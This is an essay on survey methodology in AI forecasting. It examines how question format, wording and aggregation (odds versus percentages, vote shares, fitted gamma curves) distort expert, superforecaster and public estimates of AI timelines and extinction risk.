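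Vasco Grilo raised a different possibility, that forecasters are estimating the wrong event. XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. With 8 billion people alive, that requires 99.99994% of them to die. A disaster that kills 99.9% would leave 8 million survivors, but someone who imagines one might well report its probability as the probability of extinction. Grilo suggested asking about several intermediate levels of loss. Asking for odds wouldn't correct this mistake, because forecasters would still be estimating the wrong event.

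In November 2025 Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, wrote that LEAP was testing how sensitive its panel's answers are to framing and to the way they are collected, and that the institute would publish the results. He also objected to treating the 750,000-fold drop as typical of surveys, because he regards it as a problem with measuring very small probabilities. He seems right about the size of the drop, since asking for odds is unlikely to turn a 40% forecast for a benchmark result into one in a million. But people do use very small probabilities when they forecast extinction, so his objection is no reason to worry less about those forecasts.

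### ESPAI's 5% and 10%

AI researchers have given percentages for extinction too. In 2023 the ESPAI team asked them about it in three ways. The median was 5% for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and also 5% with "within the next 100 years" added to the question. The median was 10% when the team asked about human inability to control advanced AI systems causing the same outcome.

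These answers don't fit together well. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind. A single person who gave 10% for the part and 5% for the whole would be contradicting herself. Describing how the disaster would happen probably made it easier to imagine, and people often judge an event more likely when they can picture it. Rounding may also exaggerate the difference, since someone undecided between 5% and 10% is unlikely to write 7%.

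A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that researchers write "5%" to mean "very unlikely", and that their real estimate is far smaller. AI Impacts' think-aloud tests should identify someone who has misunderstood the event, but they are less likely to identify someone who would have written 1 in 100,000 if the survey had asked for odds.

The sceptic's argument could explain away the typical researcher's concern about extinction, but not that of the large minority who gave high figures. If every researcher who wrote 5% or less on the main question really meant zero, the median would fall to zero, but the published mean of 16.2% would fall by at most five points, to 11.2%, because most of it comes from people who gave much higher answers. It is hard to read "30%" as a polite way of saying "practically impossible". How the typical researcher would answer in odds is still unknown.

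The agreement between different surveys does not answer the sceptic, because they all asked for percentages and would agree in the same way if percentages had inflated every answer. ESPAI's researchers gave 5% or 10%, XPT's experts gave 3%, and the graduates gave 2%. Before the follow-up survey, the graduates' 2% would have looked like independent confirmation of the experts' 3%. The graduates are the only one of these groups that the institute also asked for odds, and in that format they gave 1 in 30 million.

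The agreement is also partly accidental, because the surveys' questions were about different things. ESPAI's question includes severe disempowerment, so it covers futures in which billions survive under the control of machines, and its main version has no deadline. XPT's question counts only futures in which nearly everyone dies by 2100. A researcher could consistently give 5% on ESPAI's question and 0.5% on XPT's, and so look ten times as worried in the first survey even without anchoring.

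### A vote share reported as a probability

Even in a single publication, percentages can stand for very different things. The institute's 2025 announcement of its expert panel, *Introducing LEAP*, gives these figures:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 60% that AI will substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | A probability |
| 18% of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | A forecast of a quantity |
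| 23% of experts predict that AI will saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030 | A share of today's experts |
| 23% of panelists will say that the world is closest to a "rapid progress" scenario | A forecast of how people will vote |

Only the first row shows a probability. The two 23% figures are unrelated, but a reader skimming the announcement could easily take both for probabilities.

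The institute itself originally reported a forecast of what LEAP's panelists would choose as if it were the probability of an event. The panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and finds new cures for cancer. The panelists then predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

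Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning, and a forecast that 23% of panelists will choose a scenario likewise doesn't give the chance that the scenario comes true. In Bouchard's clearest example, researchers ask what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. The sensible answers are close to 0% and 100%, however uncertain the eruption is.

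Progress in AI is less clear-cut than an eruption, so the panelists will probably disagree. To see what that does to the answers, suppose that Vera thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario anyway, because people read the descriptions differently. The average share she should expect is

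0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%.

Vera's answer of 21.5% is more than twice her own probability, but it is the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. The same opinion about AI would have led her to a different answer under another rule or question. If the rule had penalised the size of the error rather than its square, her best answer would have been 15%, the share she expects in the more likely case. If the survey had asked how likely the rapid scenario was to win the most votes, she would probably have said about 10%.

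The calculation also works in reverse. If *s* is the expected share of votes, *a* the share expected if rapid progress happens, and *b* the share expected if it doesn't, then the forecaster's own probability is (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*). These are some of the beliefs that could lie behind an answer of 23%:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Forecaster's own probability |
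|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The vote share equals the probability in the first row, where the panel never makes a mistake. The other rows show that the probability could be lower or higher than the vote share. LEAP did not ask for any of the numbers in the first two columns, so nobody can convert the published 23% into a probability.

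The institute's staff defended the question. They argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes, so it can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, also argued that asking about the panel helps filter out personal stubbornness, because a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what his colleagues will say. Karger added that the report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and that this question did not overturn them.

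These are good reasons to ask about votes, but they don't justify calling the answers probabilities. The institute accepted this, and by 2 December 2025 it had corrected the report and the announcement. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction fixes the description of the question but doesn't show which question people thought they were answering. The scenarios fill more than three pages, and many respondents may have reached the end and written down how likely they thought each scenario was. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, later said he had misread the question. If the institute's own authors could confuse a vote share with a probability, members of the public could too.

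This confusion could make groups seem to disagree about AI progress when they don't. If superforecasters and members of the public all share Vera's beliefs, superforecasters who read the question carefully will write 21.5%, while members of the public who answer with their own probability will write 10% and seem to expect much slower progress. The groups could also differ in how much they trust the panel. Someone who gives rapid progress the same 10% chance, but expects 50% of panelists to recognise it if it happens and 30% to see it if it doesn't, should write 32%. She would seem the most confident of rapid progress, although she differs from the others only in trusting the panel less.

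One of Bouchard's two other objections was that the institute left out the words "best matching" when it reported the results. A panelist who expects AI to stall must still choose one of the three scenarios, and the slow one is the closest. The 28% for slow progress therefore includes votes from people who think even the slow scenario predicts too much progress. Murphy agreed that the words belonged in the report.

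The other objection was that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It includes AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard argued that respondents take the label "slow" as a guide to the normal pace of progress, which pushes their answers upwards. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that the answers didn't suggest that respondents saw the slow scenario as a high bar. The average expert gave it only 28%, so most seemed to find it a reasonable floor for progress by 2030. Murphy reported that some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened.

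Bouchard replied to Tereick that nobody can detect the effect of a set of options from a single version of the question. That is correct even if the slow scenario turns out to describe 2030 well, because the options could have moved people's answers towards the truth or away from it. Measuring how far they moved would require giving some panelists a different set of options, including a scenario in which AI hardly improves.

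## When the same format affects groups differently

Two groups that fill in the same questionnaire may still respond differently to its wording and format. One may take "every task" more literally than the other, or pay more attention to the dates offered.

Suppose the invented engineers and forecasting club each split their members at random. Half of each group name the year when the milestone reaches a 50% chance. The other half give probabilities, which an analyst converts into a waiting time. The medians are:

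| | Asked for a year | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20 years | 30 years |
| Forecasting club | 25 years | 25 years |

A newspaper that asked both groups for a year would report that the engineers expect the milestone five years sooner than the club does, while one that asked for a probability would report that the engineers expect it five years later. Changing the format shifts the engineers' forecast by ten years but doesn't change the club's, and this ten-year difference in effect is the *group-by-format interaction*. Averaging the two columns makes the groups agree, but only because the average gives the formats equal weight.

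Interactions milder than a change of sign can depend on the scale. If a change of format lowers one group's probability from 40% to 20% and another's from 10% to 5%, the first group's drop is four times as large in percentage points, but both groups have halved their estimates. They responded differently if the analyst measures change in points, and identically if the analyst uses ratios. A change of sign doesn't depend on the scale, at least with medians, because any rescaling that preserves order keeps the later date later.

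### Sensitivity to the length of the forecast

Superforecasters pay more attention than other forecasters to the period a question covers. The psychologist Barbara Mellers tested this by asking one random group of superforecasters for the chance that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall within three months, and another for the chance that it would fall within six. She did the same with regular forecasters, who had entered the same tournaments with less success.

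| | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Six-month chance implied by the three-month answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 15% | 24% | 28% |
| Regular forecasters | 40% | 41% | 64% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the risk stays the same from month to month. On that assumption, the superforecasters' answers imply an even chance of collapse after about 13 months on the three-month question and 15 months on the six-month question. The regular forecasters' answers imply 4 and 8 months. The regular forecasters therefore appear to expect the collapse three times as soon as the superforecasters on the three-month question, but only twice as soon on the six-month question.

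This example is unusually extreme. In Mellers's other tests, regular forecasters did adjust for the length of the period, though not by enough.

The same weakness could reverse a comparison about AI. One group might give a milestone a 40% chance whatever date it is asked about, while the members of another all share Vera's curve. The first group would look more bullish than Vera's on a question about the next 10 years (40% against 29%), but much more sceptical on one about the next 40 years (40% against 75%).

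The risk is greatest when each respondent sees only one date, as in the Syrian experiment, and smaller in ESPAI, which shows three together. It is also unclear how much of the superforecasters' advantage comes from them as individuals. The tournament put its top performers into elite teams each year (*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*). Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, report that these teams shared more information and held more discussions than regular teams. A superforecaster who fills in an AI survey alone doesn't have that help, and may be forecasting a milestone decades away instead of months.

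### Skill with numbers

Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and decision making*, studied whether people who are good with numbers respond differently to the way a number is presented. In one experiment, participants read about a patient, Mr Jones, whom a psychiatric hospital was considering for discharge. Some read that of every 100 patients like him, "10%" would commit an act of violence in the following months. Others read that "10" would. All of them then rated the risk he posed to other people. Peters, in *Numeracy and risk perception*, gives the average ratings:

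| | "10%" | "10" |
|---|---|---|
| Less numerate | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Highly numerate | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The highly numerate participants saw considerably more risk than the others when the format was a percentage, but the two groups were almost level when it was a count. This group-by-format interaction was statistically significant, and the format effect remained after the researchers controlled for a rough measure of intelligence. However, the test statistics imply only 46 participants, about a dozen in each cell, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

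Peters's participants reacted to a number they were given, whereas forecasters have to come up with one, but the two tasks may be connected. If a count feels more alarming than the equivalent percentage, someone trying to express a given level of alarm should give a lower estimate when asked for a count. College graduates gave far lower estimates when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them for odds of extinction instead of percentages, although the lottery-like examples they saw may have caused the drop.

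If numeracy is what matters, switching from percentages to odds should change the public's forecasts more than those of AI researchers or superforecasters. It should also distort comparisons with the public more than comparisons between the other two groups, whose members are mostly comfortable with probabilities. But education doesn't guarantee numeracy. Peters also describes a study of 58 people, 91% of them graduate students, who read simulated intelligence reports that put the chance of a terrorist attack at 1%, 5% or 10%. The less numerate participants hardly distinguished between these figures and relied more on the story in the report.

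Superforecasters are better than most people at reasoning with probabilities, but they are not immune to a change of format. Mellers and colleagues gave superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates five problems that called for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. One described breast cancer screening in percentages. Another described an HIV test in counts: of 1,000 people, all 10 with HIV tested positive, and so did 40 of the others. These are the shares who got each problem right:

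| | Cancer problem, in percentages | HIV problem, in counts |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 40% | 78% |
| Regular forecasters | 18% | 49% |
| Undergraduates | 11% | 44% |

Superforecasters did best on both problems, but they gained at least as much from the easier version as the other groups did, 38 points compared with 31 and 33. The study was not designed to test formats, and the two problems differ in other ways. On a third problem, which used counts but needed more steps, only 46% of superforecasters were right. Superforecasters who made mistakes were generally about as far off as people in the other groups who did. So superforecasters are more likely to handle an awkward format correctly, but they don't always do so.

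### Experts answering about their own subject

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that experts would be less affected by a change from percentages to odds, because they already had views on the subject. Research on psychiatric patients gives some reason to doubt this.

Slovic and Monahan, in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, showed 191 young adults, most of them students, descriptions of 32 imaginary patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within three years. Half of the participants used a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The other half used a scale that ran from "less than 1 chance in 1,000" to "greater than 40%", with several options for small probabilities. The average probability was 44% on the first scale and 12% on the second.

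Part of that drop is mechanical, because nobody using the second scale could tick 80%. But the cap can't explain why the share of answers at 10% or lower rose from about 11% on the first scale to 68% on the second.

The participants' opinions of the patients changed much less than the numbers they gave. They called the patient dangerous in 37% of cases when using the first scale and 30.5% when using the second, and the patients' rankings on the two scales were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.95. The college graduates' estimates of extinction showed a similar pattern.

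Slovic and Monahan then repeated the study with forensic clinicians (psychologists and psychiatrists who work with the courts) and report that the findings held. The scale affected the clinicians' answers even though judging whether a patient is dangerous is part of their job. A fair comparison between clinicians and students would require the scale to affect both groups equally, which the replication doesn't establish.

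The same format can also affect experts in one field differently. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) found that describing a patient's risk as a frequency ("2 out of 10") led to much higher perceived risk than describing it as a probability ("20%"). They attribute this to the more frightening images that frequencies bring to mind. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues (2002) followed this up in *Communicating Violence Risk* with 226 clinical psychologists who had a professional interest in forensic work. Frequencies and vivid descriptions of the violence made the psychologists more cautious in managing patients, but only if they worked in forensic facilities.

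The format therefore affected only the psychologists with the most direct experience of violent patients. Similarly, a question that describes how people lose control of an AI system might affect researchers who work on that problem more than researchers who work on image recognition. It could just as well affect them less, since they have already thought about the details. The clinical studies don't show which would happen, because they concern decisions about individual patients, not forecasts of an unprecedented event. They do show that the format of a question can influence even people who know the subject well.

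### When the same belief produces different answers

Survey researchers say that a question has *measurement invariance* if people with the same belief give the same answers whichever group they belong to. In symbols,

P(answer | belief, group) = P(answer | belief).

Once the belief is known, learning the person's group should tell an analyst nothing more about the answer.

An interaction does not prove that invariance has failed. Suppose asking for odds divides any probability below 1% by ten and leaves the rest unchanged. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would drop from 0.38% to 0.038%, while the experts' would remain at 3%. The ratio between the groups would grow from 8 to 79 even though the same rule applied to everyone, because the groups started from different beliefs.

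The absence of an interaction between format and group also does not prove that a question is invariant across groups. If the public takes "every task" to mean "most tasks" whether the survey asks for years or for probabilities, its dates will be too early by about the same amount in both formats, and comparing the formats will not detect the misreading.

Words for probabilities show how invariance can fail. Mellers and colleagues asked superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates to put numbers on statements from an imaginary intelligence report, such as "It is likely that" China would seize a disputed shoal. There were two surveys, with five phrases in each, from "almost impossible" to "almost certain". The fitted slopes imply these distances between the two extremes:

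| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 57 points | 72 points |
| Regular forecasters | 34 points | 52 points |
| Undergraduates | 24 points | 37 points |

If a survey let people forecast in words, a superforecaster and an undergraduate who both chose "almost certain" could mean quite different probabilities. But the event a phrase referred to had about the same influence on all three groups' probabilities, so superforecasters were no better than the others at ignoring context.

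Most AI surveys avoid this problem by asking for numbers or by printing numbers beside the words. ESPAI prints numbers beside the words in some questions, and they are needed because the same word can cover different ranges in different questions. In the 2023 results that AI Impacts published, "likely" means 61–80% in a question about an intelligence explosion and 60–90% in one about whether AI systems will be able to explain their choices. "Unlikely" means 21–40% in the first and 10–40% in the second.

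No number defines a term such as "high-level machine intelligence", so printing one can't make groups interpret it the same way. For terms like this, survey researchers can use *anchoring vignettes*, which the political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced in 2004. (The name is unrelated to anchoring on a number.) A vignette is a short description of a case that every respondent judges. For example, people in one country may rate their own health higher than people in another do because they are healthier or because they have a lower standard for "good". To find out which, researchers also ask both groups to rate the health of a man described in a vignette, who gets out of breath on the stairs. Both groups read the same description, so if one group rates his health higher, it is using the scale differently.

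### A vignette for HLMI

A survey could test how people read the definition of HLMI by showing it to them with a description like this:

> A company has built a system that works without human help. It does all office, laboratory and creative work better than the best people in those jobs, at a tenth of the cost. Using robots, it also drives, cooks, builds houses and performs surgery better and more cheaply than people. But no machine can yet repair the plumbing in an old building as well as a plumber. Does high-level machine intelligence exist?

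On a literal reading of ESPAI's definition, the answer is "no", because machines have to accomplish *every* task. Anyone who answers "yes" has a less demanding milestone in mind.

Two variants would test other misreadings. In one, the system does all office work but little physical work. In the other, machines can do everything, plumbing included, but most employers still use people. The literal answer to that one is "yes", since ESPAI asks about feasibility and not adoption. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

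| Described system | Literal answer | Researchers saying "yes" | Public saying "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All office work, little physical work | No | 20% | 60% |
| Everything except old plumbing | No | 50% | 85% |
| Everything, but most employers still use people | Yes | 90% | 55% |

The first two rows would mean the public has a less capable system in mind, which should make its forecasts earlier. The third would mean more of the public is waiting for machines to take over the work, which should make its forecasts later. Without the vignettes, an analyst would see only the net effect of these differences.

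To see how much the first row alone could matter, suppose everyone in both groups expects the office system in 10 years and machines that can do everything in 30. People who think the office system counts as HLMI answer 10, and the rest answer 30. If 60% of the public but only 20% of the researchers think it counts, the public's median is 10 years and the researchers' is 30. The survey would find a 20-year gap even though both groups expect the same systems at the same times.

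An analyst could then compare only the people in each group who gave all three literal answers. These people would be forecasting the same milestone, but careful readers may hold different views about AI from the rest of their group. Asking everyone when each described system will first be possible would be safer. Both groups would then be forecasting the same thing, although the result would no longer be a forecast of HLMI.

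Vignettes work only if people apply the term to the described system in the same way as in their own forecast, and if both groups picture the same system when they read the description. The second assumption is doubtful for AI. If a vignette describes a machine that can perform surgery but can't fix a pipe, a robotics researcher may reject it as incoherent because they think the first ability implies the second, while someone from another field accepts it. The vignettes should also come after the forecast, because people who read them first would use them to interpret the definition.

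### Testing for an interaction in ESPAI

AI Impacts' 2023 results compare respondents by seniority, but only on their answers to one question about risk. Of all participants, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI's long-run impact would be "extremely bad". The share was 56.3% among those with more than 10,000 citations and 48.0% among those with at least 20 years in their field. These figures can't show whether asking for years instead of probabilities changes the answers of senior and junior researchers by different amounts. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts reports the effect of that choice for respondents as a whole.

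Anyone could test for this, because the anonymised answers and Adamczewski's code are public, and the random assignment of formats holds within any subgroup too. An analyst could fit the regression

log *T* = *a* + *bF* + *cG* + *dFG*,

where *T* is a respondent's waiting time until a 50% chance of HLMI, *F* is 1 for people who named years and 0 for people who gave probabilities, and *G* is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. The coefficient *b* is the effect of the format outside the subgroup, and *d* is the interaction. If *b* were −0.341, the format coefficient from the 2016 survey, and *d* were −0.3, naming years would shorten the wait by 29% outside the subgroup and by 47% inside it. A regression without the last term assumes that the format changes everyone's waiting time by the same proportion.

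Half of the sample gave probabilities and never stated a 50% date, so their *T* comes from a fitted curve. Curves that fit one subgroup badly could produce an apparent interaction. A cruder test avoids this by checking whether each person's answers reach a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Those who named years pass if their 50% date is 20 years away or less, and those who gave probabilities pass if they put the chance within 20 years at 50% or more. The share that passes should differ between the formats, and an interaction would appear as a larger difference in one subgroup than in another.

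If the released data include region, it would be a good subgroup to start with, because the 2016 survey found a 44-year gap between Asia and North America. Seniority is another candidate. The analyst should choose the subgroups before looking at the results, because testing more of them raises the chance of a false alarm. Three independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and ten have a 40% chance.

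ESPAI can't show whether researchers, superforecasters and the public respond differently to a format, because it surveys only researchers. Testing this would require assigning formats at random within all three groups. XPT provides percentages from experts and superforecasters, but comparing the effect of format on these two groups also requires their answers in a second format, such as odds. LEAP includes all three groups and could ask for odds, but it has only about 60 superforecasters, so a test could easily miss a large difference in how the groups respond to the format.

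## Estimating how much of a published gap comes from format

Most comparisons between groups rely on surveys that have already closed. An analyst who suspects a format effect can't give each group the other's questions, so they have to estimate the effect from what the surveys published.

Suppose the invented engineers named a year, and their median wait until a 50% chance was 20 years. The forecasting club gave probabilities, and an analyst works out from them that the club's wait is 60 years. A full comparison needs four numbers, but the surveys supply only two:

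| | Asked for a year | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20 years | ? |
| Forecasting club | ? | 60 years |

On a logarithmic scale, the gap between the two known numbers is a sum:

log 60 − log 20 = group difference + format difference + interaction.

The group difference compares the club with the engineers when both name years. The format difference is how much the engineers' answer would change if they gave probabilities instead. The interaction is any extra change that the format causes in the club. Undoing the logarithms turns the sum into a product:

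3 = group ratio × format ratio × interaction ratio.

That is one equation with three unknowns, and very different stories satisfy it:

| Engineers, if asked for a probability | Club, if asked for a year | Group ratio | Format ratio | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 60 years | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 years | 30 years | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 60 years | 20 years | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 years | 20 years | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
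| 30 years | 80 years | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the third and fourth rows the groups agree, and in the last row they disagree by more than the published gap. A larger sample would make the 20 and the 60 more precise but wouldn't fill in the question marks. Every engineer named a year and every club member gave a probability, so the group and format variables are identical and regression can't separate their effects.

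Analysts usually assume that the format changes both groups' answers by the same factor, which sets the interaction ratio to 1. If asking for probabilities doubles the forecast wait, the group ratio is 3 / 2 = 1.5. A slightly weaker assumption, that the format doubles the club's wait, gives the same result. To compare the groups as if both had named years, the analyst needs only the club's missing answer, which is 60 / 2 = 30 years, and not the answer the engineers would have given in probabilities. Evidence about how the format affects people like the club's members is therefore more useful here than evidence about how it affects people like the engineers.

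Ratios suit waiting times because the format roughly doubled AI researchers' wait for both a 10% and a 50% chance of HLMI. But a group ratio holds only for one point on the curve. Müller and Bostrom's survey, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes, asked four groups the same fixed-probability question in the early 2010s, with years on offer from 2012 onwards. Their median answers were:

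| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in conferences on AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The most-cited authors in AI | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Counted from 2012, the Greek group's predicted wait for the milestone was 0.8 times the AGI group's for a 10% chance, 1.4 times for a 50% chance and 1.5 times for a 90% chance. The Greek group therefore gave an earlier date than the AGI group at 10% but later dates at 50% and 90%, although everyone filled in the same form. An analyst who divides a published gap by a format ratio should say which probability the result applies to.

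### Bounding the effect of wording

The quickest correction is *bounding*, which requires no model. The analyst looks up how much a change in wording shifts one population's answers, then checks whether the gap between the two groups is larger than that shift.

Portfolio reports that in ESPAI's 2024 round, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the 50% date by 56 years, from 2042 to 2098. LEAP's experts gave 2050 for general AI, 8 years after ESPAI's 2042 date for HLMI. A change of wording can therefore produce a gap seven times as large within one group, so the 8-year gap is not by itself evidence that the two groups disagree.

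The groups may still disagree, and wording could just as well have hidden a much larger disagreement as produced the eight-year gap. If the differences between the two questionnaires could have moved LEAP's date by up to 56 years either way, LEAP's experts might have answered ESPAI's question about tasks with any date from 1994 to 2106. Since 1994 has already passed, adding and subtracting years is a poor method. In ratios, ESPAI's wait for the automation of all occupations was 4.1 times its wait for HLMI. Dividing and multiplying LEAP's 24-year wait by 4.1 gives a range from about 2032 to about 2125. At the early end, LEAP's experts are far more bullish than ESPAI's researchers, and at the late end they are far more sceptical.

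The true value could fall outside even this range, because the factor of 4.1 is the effect of one wording change on one group, and LEAP's question differs from ESPAI's in other ways too. If we knew the direction of the combined effect, we could discard half of the range, but the differences work in opposite directions, so we can't rule out either half.

Bounding is more informative when the gap is large and the tested wordings change answers little. Before Soares's talk, the median member of the Harvard audience put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 50%, ten times the 5% from ESPAI's researchers in 2023. Grace and colleagues gave researchers three versions of the question, and rewording the event at most doubled the typical answer. Those versions didn't test the answer bands or the instruction to assume that nobody intervenes, so the bound doesn't cover either. But a small difference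 in how the two surveys described the catastrophe is unlikely to explain the gap.

Gaps between groups that answered in the same format are another basis for comparison. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the four medians for a 50% chance span ten years. In ESPAI's 2023 round, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Both gaps are smaller than the 17 years between ESPAI's two question types that year. The 2016 round is a counterexample, with a regional gap of 44 years. Still, a ten-year difference between two expert surveys with different formats could easily come from either the respondents or the format.

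### Converting years into probabilities

*Conversion* puts both groups' answers in the same unit. The analyst fits a curve to one group's answers and reads off the same kind of quantity that the other group gave.

In 2023 the ESPAI respondents who named years gave median waits of 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. A gamma curve has two parameters, a shape that controls how the curve bends and a scale that stretches it along the time axis. With a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years, it gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those three dates, which is close enough. For this shape the formula is

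*F*(*t*) = erf(√*x*) − 2√(*x*/π) e^(−*x*), where *x* = *t*/17

and erf is the error function, which any spreadsheet can calculate. Ten years ahead, *x* is 0.588, the first term is 0.722 and the second is 0.481, so the probability is 0.241, or 24%. The same calculation for the other dates gives the second column of this table:

| Years ahead | Converted from people who named years | Given by people asked for probabilities | Converted, with the scale doubled |
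|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% | 24% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% | 50% |

The second and third columns are now in the same unit, but they still differ by 14, 20 and 31 points. Since the ESPAI team assigned the question types at random, the columns would match if conversion had removed the effect of the format, but it removed only the difference in unit. When someone is asked for a year and writes "20", any tendency of that question to produce early dates has already affected the answer, so it also affects the 50% derived from that answer using the curve.

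The choice of curve isn't to blame. Straight lines between the medians come within four points of the gamma curve at every date.

The last column uses the same curve with a scale of 34 years instead of 17, which doubles every waiting time. For the people asked for probabilities, this curve matches the answers at 10 and 40 years and misses by six points at 20. Doubling the years therefore describes the framing effect well, but that factor could be found only by comparing the two halves of the sample, not by fitting curves to the first half.

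Conversion is still often unavoidable, even within a single survey. Tom Adamczewski points out in his reanalysis for AI Impacts that ESPAI's fixed-year questions count from the date of the survey. The ten-year question meant 2032 in the 2022 round and 2033 in the 2023 round, so comparing the two rounds' forecasts for the same calendar year requires fitting a curve.

### How far to trust the fitted curve

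Respondents typed in three numbers and never saw the curve that analysts later fitted to those numbers. A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points, but generally not three. Adamczewski found that the median fit was acceptable, but in the worst fits the curve hit two of a respondent's points and missed the third, which was always the 10% or 90% point. One person thought a milestone had a 90% chance of happening within 150 years (odds of 9 to 1), but the fitted curve put it at 99.98% (odds of several thousand to 1).

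Adamczewski attributes the problem to the rule used to fit the curves. Earlier analyses chose the curve that minimised the squared error in probability, which gives a five-point miss the same weight at 50% as at 99%. But moving from 99% to 94% raises the chance of failure from 1% to 6%. He informally estimates that this rule produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. He prefers either a rule based on logarithms, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, or a flexible curve that passes through all three points.

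Neither change moved the combined forecast much. Adamczewski ran many variations and found that none had a dramatic effect, and he says he doesn't fully understand why. This may be partly because most fits were decent.

A gamma curve is probably good enough for converting a whole group's 50% date. It is much riskier for one person's 90% date, or for a subgroup of a dozen people, where two or three bad fits could move the result. *Forecasting AI Progress* also cautions that a gamma distribution always rises to 100% eventually, while some respondents may believe the milestone will never happen.

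How an analyst combines forecasts matters more than which curve they fit to each person's answers. Adamczewski rates the numerical impact of the choice of curve as "minimal" and the impact of replacing the mean with the median as "high". In his example, two forecasters give probabilities of 1% and 10%. Their mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds, another respectable method, gives 3.2%. If the lower forecaster says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls to 1.0%. Two organisations could therefore survey the same people with the same form and publish figures that differ fivefold. Before converting anything, an analyst should check that both groups' figures were combined in the same way.

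An analyst can convert medians between years and probabilities without seeing the individual answers. Adamczewski noticed that taking the median of people's years gives the same combined curve as taking the median of their probabilities, and he suspected that this was a theorem. The median probability for 2040 is at least 30% exactly when at least half of the forecasters give a probability of 30% or more by 2040, and in that case the median year for reaching 30% is 2040 or earlier. With an even number of forecasters, averaging the middle two answers can cause small discrepancies. Means don't work this way, because a single "never" distorts a mean year far more than a mean probability.

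A curve of when events will happen cannot convert a vote share such as LEAP's, because the missing information is how the panel will judge those events.

### Borrowing an effect from another sample

To remove the framing effect itself, an analyst needs a measurement of it, usually from different people. In this repair, called *adjustment*, the analyst divides one group's waiting time by a format ratio that someone else has estimated in an experiment.

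For the engineers and the club, the available estimates come from ESPAI's 2016 and 2023 rounds and the 2019 follow-up. Each one implies a different group ratio:

| Source of the format ratio | Format ratio | Club's wait divided by engineers' |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 2016 interval | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2016 regression | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 2019 regression | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 2023 combined curves | 2.0 | 1.5 |
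| High end of the 2019 interval | 2.6 | 1.2 |

The club expects the milestone later than the engineers in every row, so that conclusion holds, but the club's wait could be anywhere from a fifth longer to three times as long. The most useful number to report alongside the table is the break-even point, the format effect that would account for the whole gap. Here format would have to triple the club's wait, and none of the estimates is that large. A reader who thinks the club might be unusually sensitive to format can then judge whether a factor of three is believable.

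Copying a ratio from a paper's text without checking it can make the estimate wrong. *Forecasting AI Progress* contains the figure "57% shorter", which is probably a mistake. Using it would give a format ratio of 2.3 and make the club's wait 1.3 times the engineers' instead of 1.7 times.

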